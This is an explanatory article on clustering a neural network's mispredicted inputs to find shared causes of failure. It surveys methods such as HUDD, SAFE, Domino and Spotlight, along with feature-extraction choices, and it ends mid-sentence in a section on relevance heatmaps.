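# Clustering a Classifier's Mispredicted Samples to Find Patterns in Its Failures

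## What clustering mispredicted samples is meant to achieve

Clustering mispredicted samples is a way of analysing the errors of a trained machine-learning model. Engineers run the model on inputs whose correct answers they know, keep the inputs it gets wrong, and sort them with a clustering algorithm, a program that groups items by similarity without using labels. They hope the model failed on all the inputs in a group for the same reason, so that they can look into a few problems instead of many separate errors. Early work on the method focused on neural networks that process images for cars. Most of the work still concerns images, though researchers now also apply the method to language models.

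An engineer can't work out from a classifier's accuracy why its errors happened or whether they have anything in common. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) worked with IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for cars, on a network that classifies where a driver is looking. The network was right on 95.95 per cent of 132,630 test images, which leaves 5,371 errors. A second network, for head pose, got 1,580 of 2,825 images wrong. The obvious remedy is to look at the misclassified images. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) calls inspecting all of them infeasible, which is a little strong for a few thousand images. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) calls it expensive and prone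 to errors. The hard part is noticing what some of the images share, for example that sixty eyes among thousands have a half-hidden pupil.

Averages also hide rare conditions. The simulator that generates the gaze images draws the horizontal head angle from a range between 160 and 220 degrees, and very few images have angles near either end, where one eye nearly disappears. A network could fail on most of those images and still score well overall. The car-safety standard ISO/PAS 21448 lets engineers set a numerical target for accuracy, but Fahmy and colleagues point out that engineers remain liable for hazardous situations missing from the test set. Clustering can reveal a situation that occurs in a few dozen images if those images form their own cluster, but it cannot find one that is absent from the test set.

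### Mispredictions, faults and root causes

A *misprediction*, or failure, is an input for which the model's output is wrong. A classifier's output is wrong when the predicted label differs from the true label. When the output is a number, someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Fahmy and colleagues counted a face-landmark network's output as wrong when its predicted points were on average more than four pixels from the true ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, counted errors in predicted steering angles at eleven thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees and averaged the counts.

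A *fault* is the defect in the model that produces one or more mispredictions. The term comes from dependability engineering. *What is a fault?* (2017) quotes the definition by Laprie and colleagues, "the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". In an ordinary program, a developer can check a hypothesized cause by changing the suspect line and rerunning the program. A neural network has no such line, so its faults remain inferences from its errors.

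*Root cause* is the most ambiguous of these terms. Fahmy and colleagues start from the usual engineering definition, a source of a defect whose removal reduces or removes the defect, and then look for it in the characteristics of the inputs. In one of their examples, a network labels most female doctors as nurses because its training set contains few female doctors, and an engineer discovers this by noticing that the misclassified doctors have long hair. The training set's imbalance needs repair, but in this literature "root cause" usually means a characteristic the images share, such as the long hair. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) state in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* that they look for root causes in the characteristics of the input images. The same characteristic is called a *failure scenario* when it is stated as a condition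 under which the model tends to fail, such as "the head is turned so far that one eye is hidden".

Clusters from the gaze network showed what the mispredicted images had in common, but a person had to infer the fault from that before choosing a repair. Some clusters contained eyes looking close to the border between two classes, and adding more training images of that kind is a sensible response. Another contained eyes looking straight at the centre. None of the network's eight output classes was "centre", so it could not classify these images correctly, and the repair was to add a class.

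### The three steps on an invented example

Suppose a driver-monitoring classifier labels each frame from a cabin camera as "watching the road", "looking away" or "eyes closed". On 12,000 test frames it makes 400 mistakes. An engineer passes those 400 frames through three steps:

1. Feature extraction turns each frame into a vector of, say, 512 numbers (its features) that summarise what the frame contains.
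2. Dimensionality reduction replaces each long vector with a shorter one, perhaps ten numbers, while keeping as much as it can of how the frames differ.
3. A clustering algorithm puts frames whose short vectors lie close together into the same group, and some algorithms leave the oddities in no group at all.

A *pipeline* is one choice of method and settings for each step. Suppose this one yields nine clusters and 35 leftover frames. The engineer looks at five frames from each cluster, which means 45 pictures instead of 400. One cluster has 62 frames of drivers in sunglasses. Another has nearly black frames, recorded at night with the cabin light off. A third has 28 frames of the same man in the same red jacket. The classifier wrongly classified him as asleep in some and distracted in others, and nothing in the pictures explains why he should be difficult to classify.

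### The similarity assumption

The algorithm groups frames by resemblance, which is why the man in the red jacket has a cluster to himself. To infer a cause from a cluster, the engineer has to assume that inputs with similar features fail for the same reason. Fahmy and colleagues call this an intuition, and Zhang and colleagues assume it holds for every cluster in their measurements. It can be tested by planting known causes of failure or by retraining on single clusters, and the results so far partly support it.

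Many uses also require that inputs in different clusters fail for different reasons, which is a separate and often debatable claim. When Attaoui and colleagues clustered head-pose errors, they obtained one cluster in which the right eye was hidden and another in which the left eye was. They consider the separation useful because the training set might lack examples of only one side. Someone else could fairly say that the method found the same cause, a hidden eye, twice. How finely to divide causes depends on what the engineer intends to do about them, which can't be determined from distances between feature vectors.

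The clusters therefore depend on what the features record. If the features mostly encode clothing and seat colour, the clusters will group samples by clothing and seat colour. A similar problem arises with language models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProbeLLM* that features computed from the prompt alone tend to group failures by topic, which lumps together different kinds of mistake within a topic. They therefore compute the features from the prompt together with a language model's description of the error. *FailureScope* (2026) relies even less on similarity between texts. Across 1,253 hard tasks and 18 models, the record of which models failed on a task organised the failures better than the task's wording did, so inputs that look nothing alike can still belong in the same group.

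### Where the method came from

Researchers grouped software failures by cause before they applied the idea to neural networks. *Automated Support for Classifying Software Failure Reports* (2003) applied pattern classification to profiles of failed program runs to group failures with the same or similar causes and to judge how frequent and severe each defect was. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used the term "failure indexing" for the closely related task of identifying failures that come from the same fault, so that developers can decide which to diagnose first.

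For neural networks, the starting point is HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), which Fahmy and colleagues introduced in 2020. For every misclassified image, HUDD computes a heatmap of how much each neuron contributed to the output, then gradually merges images with similar heatmaps into clusters. On six networks with 506 to 5,371 errors each, it produced 14 to 71 clusters per network. An engineer who looks at five images per cluster would inspect 1.5 to 23 per cent of the errors. Clustering reduces the inspection work most when there are many errors, because the number of clusters grows much more slowly than the number of errors.

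Heatmaps require access to the inside of the network, and companies often buy networks that they cannot modify. SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), which Attaoui and colleagues published in 2022, avoids this problem because it needs only the images that the network mispredicted. It extracts features from them with VGG-16, an image-recognition network already trained on a large public collection of photographs, shortens the features with principal component analysis, and clusters them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. In the paper's running example, SAFE converts each of 1,580 head-pose errors into a vector of 512 numbers, shortens each vector to 256, and groups the errors into 20 clusters. The same group later described HUDD and SAFE as the first use of unsupervised learning to find root causes of neural-network failures.

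*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021), which appeared within weeks of SAFE, instead used the clusters to estimate the number of faults in a network. It kept the same three steps but used different algorithms for the second and third, and it added the true and predicted classes to each feature vector. It then counted each cluster as one fault. For a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, clustering 1,384 test errors and 2,191 training errors gave an estimate of 177 faults.

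### Three uses, with different demands

The first use of clustering is to explain failures. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a network that detects what occupies a car seat. A cluster of images showing child seats with bags in them would lead an engineer to suspect that the network misclassifies bags. The engineer could then retrain it on more such images or, if that fails, add a radar sensor. In safety analysis, engineers also estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it could do. Bags in child seats may be very common, but they cause false alarms, whereas an error in gaze detection may keep the system from detecting that the driver has stopped watching the road.

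For this purpose, a cluster has to be uniform enough that an engineer can identify its theme from a handful of pictures. If one scenario is split over two clusters, the engineer reads the same explanation twice. Merging two scenarios into one cluster is worse, because the engineer may miss one of them. If nine tenths of a cluster's pictures show sunglasses and one tenth show a dark cabin, five pictures picked at random will all show sunglasses about 59 per cent of the time, and the analysis will then leave out the dark cabin.

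For retraining, the clusters help an engineer choose which images to label from a large unlabelled pool when there is only enough money to label some. HUDD assigns each new image to the nearest cluster of old errors and selects the closest ones, taking more from the larger clusters. After labelling, it duplicates images until all clusters have equal weight, so that rare causes of error are not underrepresented. Fahmy and colleagues note that inspecting the clusters has no bearing on this part of the procedure, so nobody needs to know what any cluster means. The procedure does require a way to assign new inputs to the old clusters, and a pool in which the model fails about as often, and for about the same reasons, as on the test set. *MedQ-Engine* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that judge the quality of medical images, using the centre of each failure cluster as a search query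 for new training data.

Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy on the six networks by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points. But two baselines used the same number of new images, selected without the clusters, and on each network the better baseline finished only 0.30 to 2.08 points behind HUDD. On all but the gaze network, most of the improvement came from having more data.

Counting faults is the most demanding use of clustering. Researchers on testing need a score to compare methods for choosing test inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that the number of mispredictions is a poor score because many mispredictions repeat the same problem. In the invented example, the engineer learns less from a test set with 50 errors that all involve sunglasses than from one with 20 errors spread over six clusters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore score a test set by the number of clusters from which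 it contains at least one input. Zhang and colleagues report both this count and the number of mispredictions when they compare 15 selection methods.

Now the number of clusters itself has to be right, and a split that would merely annoy an engineer adds a fault to the tally. HUDD and SAFE ran on the same six tasks, and their counts differ a good deal:

| Network | HUDD clusters | SAFE clusters |
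|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 25 |
| Drowsiness | 14 | 26 |
| Head pose | 17 | 24 |
| Face landmarks | 71 | 64 |
| Eyeglasses | 14 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 9 |

Part of the difference comes from the networks. Attaoui and colleagues retrained all but the landmark network ten times and report the median count, so the two methods did not cluster identical errors. Retraining alone is unlikely to explain the eyeglasses detector's drop from fourteen faults to two. In some methods, a user setting also affects the count. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which groups the failures of AI agents, keeps splitting a group until its members are more alike on average than any of them is to a failure outside the group, by a margin that the user sets. A larger margin can produce more and narrower groups.

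Researchers still use such counts because they have few alternatives. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, define faults as distinct root causes of failures and estimate them with the pipeline and settings of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. They report that their method for selecting test images improves the fault detection rate by 18.3 per cent on average. This is an improvement in the number of clusters reached, which is an improvement in faults found only to the extent that the similarity assumption holds in both directions.

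## Choosing which samples to cluster

HUDD, SAFE and the fault-counting method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues first discard the inputs that the model got right. Other methods group all the data and look for groups in which the model fails unusually often. Researchers call such a group an *error slice*, and the search for them *slice discovery*. The two approaches can rank the same two problems in opposite order.

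### Larger clusters and higher risks

Clustering only the errors can hide which kind of image a classifier handles worst. Suppose a classifier is tested on 800 images taken by day and 200 taken at night, and it fails on 40 of the day images and 20 of the night images. Its error rate is 5 per cent by day and 10 per cent at night. If a pipeline that receives only the 60 errors works perfectly, it returns a day cluster of 40 and a night cluster of 20, so an engineer who starts with the largest cluster will start with the day images. That cluster is larger only because the test set has four times as many day images, which the engineer can't tell from the errors alone.

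*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi et al., 2020) separates these effects with two quantities. A cluster's *error rate* is the fraction of its images that the model misclassifies. Its *error coverage* is the fraction of all test-set errors that fall in the cluster.

| Group | Images | Failures | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
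| Day | 800 | 40 | 5% | 67% |
| Night | 200 | 20 | 10% | 33% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 100% |

Every image in an errors-only cluster is a failure, so the cluster's error rate is always 100 per cent. Such clusters can differ only in coverage, their share of all failures, and ranking them by coverage is the same as ranking them by size. Singla and colleagues instead rank groups by error rate multiplied by error coverage. Day and night then tie at 0.033, which seems fair because night has twice the error rate but half as many failures.

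Coverage also depends on the mix of images in the test set. If the car spends half its driving time at night, and the error rates are the same on the road as in the test set, 1,000 images from the road would include 25 day failures and 50 night failures. An engineer needs the error rates to correct for the test set's mix.

Base rates also help the engineer decide whether a property is related to the failures. Sunglasses appear in 62 of the driver-monitoring classifier's 400 mispredicted frames. If 1,860 of the 12,000 frames show sunglasses, the classifier fails on 3.3 per cent of those frames, the same as its overall rate, and the engineer has no reason to blame sunglasses. If only 200 frames show sunglasses, it fails on 31 per cent of them.

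Correct predictions are especially useful when the failures have something missing, because an absence is hard to notice by looking only at failures. Singla and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict an image classifier's failures from features of the images. The classifier got 30.9 per cent of all purse images wrong, but 41.8 per cent of those with a low value on a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. These images, which presumably lacked buckles, made up about 47 per cent of the purse images and accounted for 64 per cent of the failures.

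An error rate also needs a baseline, and *LADDER* (2024) compares each slice with the rest of its own class. If a detector misses 30 per cent of cyclists and 5 per cent of everything else, almost any group of cyclists will have an error rate above the overall rate. Comparing each group with the other cyclists shows which groups are harder to detect.

### How slice discovery uses correct predictions

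*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method that clusters the samples in each class without looking at which predictions were wrong. It clusters them by their features in the classifier's last layer before the output. The classifier's prediction is a fixed function of those features, so if two kinds of image had the same distribution of features, the classifier would do equally well on both. When it does worse on one kind, their features must be distributed differently, and a larger gap in accuracy makes the two kinds easier to separate. GEORGE then calculates the accuracy in each cluster and uses the lowest as an estimate of the accuracy on the worst hidden subclass.

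On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a hair-colour classifier classified 95.7 per cent of all images correctly, but only 40.3 per cent of those in its worst subclass, blond men. Its accuracy on GEORGE's worst cluster was 56.7 per cent, which is low enough to reveal a problem but understates how serious it is. In every run, one cluster captured at least 88 per cent of the blond men in the training data, but as few as 14 per cent of that cluster's images may have shown blond men, and the other images lowered its error rate.

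Clustering within classes also misses a failure scenario that affects several classes at once. d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, therefore search the whole feature space for one compact region where the model's loss is high. Loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is highest for confident mistakes. Each input $i$, with features $x_i$, gets the weight

$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\ 0),$$

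where $\mu$ is the centre of the region and a larger $\tau$ makes the region smaller. An optimiser chooses both to maximise the weighted average loss, while the weights must add up to at least a minimum size. Without that minimum, the region could shrink onto the single worst input. The team settled on 2 per cent of the dataset for images and 5 per cent for other data. To find another region, they lower the losses of the inputs already covered and search again.

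On Amazon reviews, the first region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which a sentiment model trained on English consistently classified as negative. In a controlled test, the team scrambled the labels of 50 images of one kind, such as one breed of dog, in a set of 3,000 and checked how well each method recovered the 50. Over 600 runs, Spotlight typically reached an F1 score of about 0.7, which combines the share of the 50 that a method finds with the share of its selection that is right. Ordinary mixture clustering often did much worse, and GEORGE did worse still. The test put GEORGE at a disadvantage because scrambling spread the errors over several classes.

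Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, wanted to find several slices at once. Their motivating example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays partly by recognising the drain that doctors insert to treat them. It often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who have not yet been treated. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that appending each input's loss to its feature vector often fails to make clustering sensitive to errors, probably because the other features outweigh a single number.

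Domino instead fits a mixture model, which describes the data as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group $j$ has its own distribution of features $z$, true labels $y$ and predicted labels $\hat y$. The fitting procedure maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $S_j$ means that the input belongs to group $j$. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary clustering on features. Raising $\gamma$ pulls together inputs with the same true and predicted labels, at some cost in resemblance, and Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those whose predicted labels differ most in frequency from the true ones. This criterion has a blind spot, since a group with equal numbers of false alarms and misses has matching frequencies and looks healthy. Domino reduces the danger by starting each group from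 one combination of true and predicted label.

Across 1,235 test settings with known slices, Domino found the slice in 36 per cent, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed the rest, although some of the trained models probably had other real weaknesses that nobody had labelled. A much simpler baseline ignores features and groups inputs only by true and predicted label. It beat Domino on one type of slice, where the model relied on a correlated property such as the chest drain. Most of the collapsed lungs that such a model misses have no drain, so the misses are already close to the slice.

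Spotlight did poorly in that comparison, and d'Eon and colleagues suspect that its learning rate was too low. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, later ran Domino and Spotlight on the same benchmark. For slices that were rare in the training data, 52.5 per cent of Domino's ten highest-ranked inputs belonged to the known slice, against 28.7 per cent for Spotlight. For correlated properties, the gap was small, at 36.2 against 32.3 per cent. PlaneSpot, another clustering method, came last on both kinds of slice.

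### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Yu and colleagues link each input to its nearest neighbours, then select a limited share of the data by optimising for both high losses and many links among the selected inputs. On the rare slices, the figure was 61.1 per cent, compared with Domino's 52.5. *AIA²* (2026) stays closer to ordinary clustering. It joins each input's features to the model's whole vector of predicted probabilities, which is multiplied by a weight so the user can keep the features from dominating the predictions.

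Other recent methods replace clustering with tags. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes this approach as a response to clusters that people found incoherent and hard to interpret. A person or an AI model first tags every image with attributes, and a program then looks for combinations of tags with high error rates. Since correct predictions get tags too, finding base rates takes no extra work. *HiBug2* (2025), which gets its tags from a GPT model, argues that tagging errors matter little because a few mistagged images don't change a slice's average. That is true of a slice with 500 images, but less so of one with 12. *FailureAtlas* itself studies image generators, so researchers can write new prompts to get more examples of a condition instead of depending on the mix in a fixed test set, though every prompt takes computing time.

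For an object detector, a sample can be a whole image or a single object. A street photograph may contain twenty faces, of which the detector misses one behind an umbrella. If the analysis marks the whole photograph as an error, the nineteen detected faces obscure the pattern. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, treats each object as a sample. Its samples include the objects the detector found, those it missed, and the regions where it reported something that wasn't there.

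GH-ESD also skips clustering and instead tests conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes these conditions, some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the data. A second model, which takes both images and text as input, scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises. For the hypothesis that the detector fails on partly hidden faces, eight of the ten highest-ranked samples belonged to the known slice when the analysis used objects, compared with six when it used whole images.

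On the team's own benchmark, the same measure averaged 0.73 for GH-ESD and 0.63 for HiBug2. This benchmark is cleaner than real data because the team removed all failures outside the slices its experts had defined, by replacing the detectors' predictions there with the correct answers. The test for rising errors improved the F1 score by only 3.7 per cent on average over a plain error-rate threshold. Much of GH-ESD's advantage seems to come from the wording of its conditions. In meaning, 74 per cent of its 102 slices matched a known slice, compared with 36 per cent of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations.

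In regression testing, slices with no failures can be as useful as those with many. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups the tests of a language-model system that repairs software bugs. It looks for slices in which nearly all tests pass or nearly all fail, so that a few tests can stand in for the rest after the system changes. Its slices were more consistent than those from two standard clustering algorithms. Other recent work, such as *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), still clusters only misclassified samples.

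### Which errors to include

Someone who clusters errors usually wants more of them, and the training set, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues also used, is an obvious source. Yu and colleagues advise against relying on training data, since a network may fit it almost perfectly, and the few remaining mistakes reveal little about new inputs. The counts for the six models of Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the model:

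| Dataset and model | Training errors | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 8,055 (13.4%) | 1,215 (12.2%) |
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-1 | 9,754 (16.3%) | 1,542 (15.4%) |
| Clothing, LeNet-4 | 5,636 (9.4%) | 1,157 (11.6%) |
| Small photographs, 12-layer network | 1,173 (2.3%) | 1,707 (17.1%) |
| Small photographs, ResNet20 | 2,191 (4.4%) | 1,384 (13.8%) |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 151 (0.2%) | 3,009 (11.6%) |

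The digit models fail about as often on training images as on new ones, so their training errors are probably ordinary. The house-number model has nearly memorised its training set, so its 151 remaining training errors may well be unusual, and they add little to the 3,009 test errors. Mixing the two sources also makes any estimate of error rates unreliable, because error rates should be measured on data the model wasn't trained on. Singla and colleagues nevertheless used training images because their validation set had only 50 images per class, compared with about 1,300 in the training set.

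For numeric outputs, the failure threshold can separate inputs that belong together. With the four-pixel limit for face landmarks, a face with an average error of 4.1 pixels is included in the analysis and one with 3.9 is not, although the two may fail for the same reason. Repeating the clustering with a stricter and a looser limit can show which clusters persist. Methods that use loss, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, avoid the problem because they can use the size of each error directly.

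Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. When d'Eon and colleagues looked at the Amazon reviews with the highest losses, almost all had the wrong label. One reviewer called a CD a waste of money and thought one star was too generous, but the dataset recorded a rating of four or five stars. Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If 50 of 10,000 test labels are wrong, they can account for at most about 4 per cent of the errors of a model with 88 per cent accuracy, but up to half the errors of a model with 99 per cent. But deleting every suspicious sample before clustering can remove evidence of why the model fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues list label errors concentrated in one part of the training data as a common cause of failure. For instance, an automatic labelling rule may go wrong on images from one type of scanner. Clustering first and then checking the labels in each cluster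 is safer.

### Labels as extra features

Aghababaeyan and colleagues add the true and predicted classes, as two numbers, to the 512 image features because a network can misclassify similar-looking images in different ways. They believe this makes the clusters better reflect common causes. But it can also separate failures that share a cause. If a network misclassifies ten dark photographs of cats as dogs and ten more as frogs, the added labels move the two sets further apart, and a method that counts each cluster as a fault may then count darkness as two faults.

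The label encoding also matters, because using a single number per class puts the classes in a meaningless order. In the usual numbering of the small-photograph dataset, cat is 3, deer is 4 and dog is 5, so mistaking something for a cat counts as closer to mistaking it for a deer than to mistaking it for a dog. Domino avoids this by treating labels as categories, and its $\gamma$ controls how much weight they get. In the version with two added numbers, their influence depends on their scale relative to the other 512.

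### When few errors remain

The models in the table classify 83 to 88 per cent of test images correctly, which is poor for handwritten digits and leaves many errors to cluster. A model with 99 per cent accuracy would leave only 100 errors in 10,000 images. If 20 failure scenarios each produced five of those errors, a clustering algorithm could easily label such small groups as noise.

Keeping the correct predictions helps a little, since 200 night images can form a cluster even if only two of them fail. But an error rate based on two failures is very uncertain. If the classifier in the first example failed on four day images and two night images, the error rate at night would still be twice the daytime rate, at 1 per cent against 0.5, but one fewer night failure would make the rates equal. A search through many slices will also find some that look bad by chance. Eyuboglu and colleagues guard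 against this by forming slices on one part of the data and evaluating them on another.

### Matching the design to the question

Clustering only the errors is usually enough for an engineer who wants to know what kinds of failure exist or which new images to label for retraining. It's also the natural choice for estimating the number of faults, since inputs that the model handles correctly don't reveal any. The engineer needs the correct predictions as well to decide which condition is most dangerous, or whether a condition such as wearing sunglasses affects the model's accuracy at all. GEORGE suits weaknesses hidden inside one class, while Spotlight and Domino can also find weaknesses that cross classes. For object detectors, each sample should be an object rather than a whole image.

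The engineer can also cluster only the errors. Once someone can name a cluster's theme, the engineer can check how often that theme occurs among the correct predictions. In the day-and-night example, the engineer would sort the other 940 images, or a random sample of about 200, into day and night.

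## Turning each sample into features

The clustering algorithm compares samples only through their feature vectors, so the program that computes these vectors, the *feature extractor*, determines which differences between samples the algorithm can detect. If the extractor first rescales every camera frame to the same average brightness, a frame from a dark cabin can get the same vector as one from a bright cabin. No clustering algorithm could then find a cluster of dark frames.

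A property can also be present in the features and still have no effect on the clusters. The usual distance adds up the squared differences over all features. Suppose darkness changes 10 of 512 features by 1 each, and different clothes change 200 features by 0.5 each. The squared distance is 50 between two dark frames of people in different clothes, but 10 between a dark and a bright frame of the same person, so the algorithm will group these frames by clothing.

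### Networks pretrained on other data

Engineers often extract features with a network that someone else trained for another task. SAFE uses VGG-16, which was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. The engineer scales each mispredicted image to 224 by 224 pixels and runs it through the network. Convolutional layers slide small filters over the image, each responding to a certain pattern, and pooling layers shrink the resulting grids of numbers. The features are the output of the last pooling layer, which comes before the part of the network that chooses a class.

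Attaoui and colleagues describe the final step as flattening the grid into a vector. VGG-16's last grid has 7 by 7 positions and 512 channels, so their vector of 512 numbers probably holds one number per channel. Such a vector records how strongly each pattern appears in the image but loses most information about where. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, two other ImageNet networks, give 2,048 features each. The team chose VGG-16 over these because it gives fewer features, and over the deeper VGG-19 because it runs faster.

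The choice of layer affects which properties of a sample the features capture. Layers near the input respond to edges, shapes and textures, which occur in almost any image, while layers near the output respond more to whatever separates the classes the network learned. Early layers should capture noise and blur well because these change textures, but recognising a bag in a child seat takes later layers.

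The same approach works for text. Zhang and colleagues ran misclassified film reviews through three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and took the features from each model's second-to-last layer. The choice of model greatly affected the clusters' quality scores.

A pretrained extractor can detect conditions that nobody considered when training the tested model, provided that they resemble something in the extractor's own training data. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) argues that this dependence limits the approach, because the tested model's data may be very different from the extractor's, or of another type, such as audio or graphs.

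### Newer encoders

Newer general-purpose extractors, or encoders, include DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP. CLIP learns from images paired with captions, so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar vectors. Domino used CLIP in 2022, but recent work on counting faults still uses older networks.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use both kinds of features. Their method for selecting test images uses CLIP to match every image with the ten most similar concepts from a large list, and estimates how often each concept occurs with a failure. But they cluster the failures on VGG-16 features to count the faults that the selected images reveal. If two faults produce images with similar VGG-16 features, the evaluation will count them as one, even if CLIP separates them easily. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-50 for handwritten digits and road images because it had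 done best in Attaoui and colleagues' comparison of 99 pipelines. That comparison covered only images from cars and driving, so it offers little evidence about digits.

None of the studies discussed here compares DINOv2, CLIP or similar encoders with VGG-16 or ResNet-50 for clustering mispredictions while keeping the other steps fixed. Tests of Domino against other methods don't isolate the effect of the encoder, since those methods also group samples differently.

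### Fine-tuning the extractor

An engineer who finds ImageNet features too general can adapt the extractor to the task by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Attaoui and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Copy every layer of the pretrained network except the output layer.
2. Add a new output layer with one output for each class in the task, and give it random weights.
3. Freeze the layers near the input, so that their weights stay the same.
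4. Train the other layers on labelled images from the task for 100 passes through the data, or until the loss stops improving.

Fine-tuning can erase useful features. Suppose the task is to tell whether a car's back seat is empty, and no training image contains a washing machine. A filter that responds to washing machines then does nothing to reduce the loss, and training may overwrite it. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. If the classifier later mispredicts images with a washing machine on the back seat, the fine-tuned extractor may have no feature left to group them by.

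Attaoui and colleagues set up this situation by adding everyday objects, such as washing machines, to images of back seats, and noise, blur or darkness to other images. They kept all the altered images out of the fine-tuning data, because an engineer can't collect examples of a failure that nobody has foreseen. The fine-tuned extractors produced less pure clusters than the original networks. The team explains that the fine-tuned features grouped the images by older problems, such as closeness to the border between two classes, instead of by the added condition.

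Attaoui and colleagues fine-tuned on the test set to save time, which may have made this worse. The test set includes the original mispredicted images with their correct labels, so fine-tuning on it favors features that separate those images by true class, regardless of why the classifier failed on them. But fine-tuning also produced impure clusters for failures that were already in the test set, where one might expect it to help. The team suspects that the extractors had overfitted to the most frequent scenarios.

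### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a short vector, and its decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the image from that vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error, for example

$$\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2.$$

The engineer then discards the decoder and uses $E(x)$ as the features. This requires only images from the same task, not labels or access to the tested model.

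This error measure gives most weight to whatever covers many pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a pupil 10 pixels wide takes up less than 0.2 per cent of the area. Leaving it out adds very little error, whereas getting the colour of the seat wrong adds a lot. An autoencoder could therefore miss the half-hidden pupils that HUDD's clusters revealed.

Unforeseen conditions are a problem for autoencoders too. Attaoui and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary training images, so training did not reward the encoder for recording masks or camera noise. They think this may be why the clusters were less pure than those from pretrained networks. They add that it is hard to predict, without trying, whether an autoencoder will capture an unforeseen condition. For instance, when a misconfigured camera shrinks an image and surrounds it with black, a feature that responds to bright pixels near the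 border would register the change even though the encoder was never trained on such images.

### The tested model's hidden layers

The tested model already computes features whenever it makes a prediction. GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot all use those from the last layer before the output. The model's own features take almost no extra computation and don't depend on an outside network, which is useful for unusual data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, studied Android apps represented as lists of 10,000 yes-or-no properties, about 99 per cent of them "no". They took features from the first hidden layer of DeepDrebin and BasicDNN, the two malware detectors they were testing.

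The last layer mainly keeps information that affects the prediction. Suppose the driver-monitoring classifier reports "eyes closed" whenever it detects no eye. Frames of drivers in sunglasses and frames of drivers in dark cabins then have nearly the same last-layer features, so they fall into one cluster. This cluster may be more useful for repairing the classifier than two separate ones, because it shows that the classifier treats undetected eyes as closed. However, it will confuse someone who wants a list of difficult driving conditions. Features from an earlier layer might keep the two conditions apart.

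Later processing can't restore a property that a layer has discarded. This also affects the concepts that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assign to new images. To save time, they use a linear map to translate the tested model's own features into CLIP's format instead of running CLIP on these images. If the tested model's features no longer distinguish sunglasses from darkness, the translated features won't either.

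### Relevance heatmaps

HUDD computes its heatmaps of each neuron's contribution with *layer-wise relevance propagation*. The network first processes the image as usual while the program records every neuron's activation. The program then starts from the score of the predicted class and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time. For an ordinary fully connected layer, neuron $i$ receives the relevance

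$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{a_i w_{il}^{+}}{\sum_{m} a_m w_{ml}^{+}}\, R_l,$$

where $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{il}^{+}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $l$ in the next layer (or zero if the weight is negative), and $R_l$ is the relevance that neuron $l$ has already received. Suppose neuron $l$ has a relevance of 8 and two inputs with activations of 3 and 1, both with a weight of 0.5. They contributed 1.5 and 0.5 to neuron $l$, so they receive relevances of 6 and 2.

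When a network has many numeric outputs, the backward pass can start from any of them. For the face landmark network, Fahmy and colleagues started from the landmark with the largest error. They also clustered the images separately for each of seven parts of the face, such as the mouth or the left eye, which is why HUDD produced as many as 71 clusters for this network.

To compare two images, HUDD uses their heatmaps from the same layer. It first rescales each entry with the smallest and largest values found in that layer across all the mispredicted images:

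$$\tilde H_{ij} = \frac{H_{ij} - \min_L}{\max_L - \min_L}.$$

The distance between images $a$ and $b$ is then the ordinary Euclidean distance between their rescaled heatmaps:

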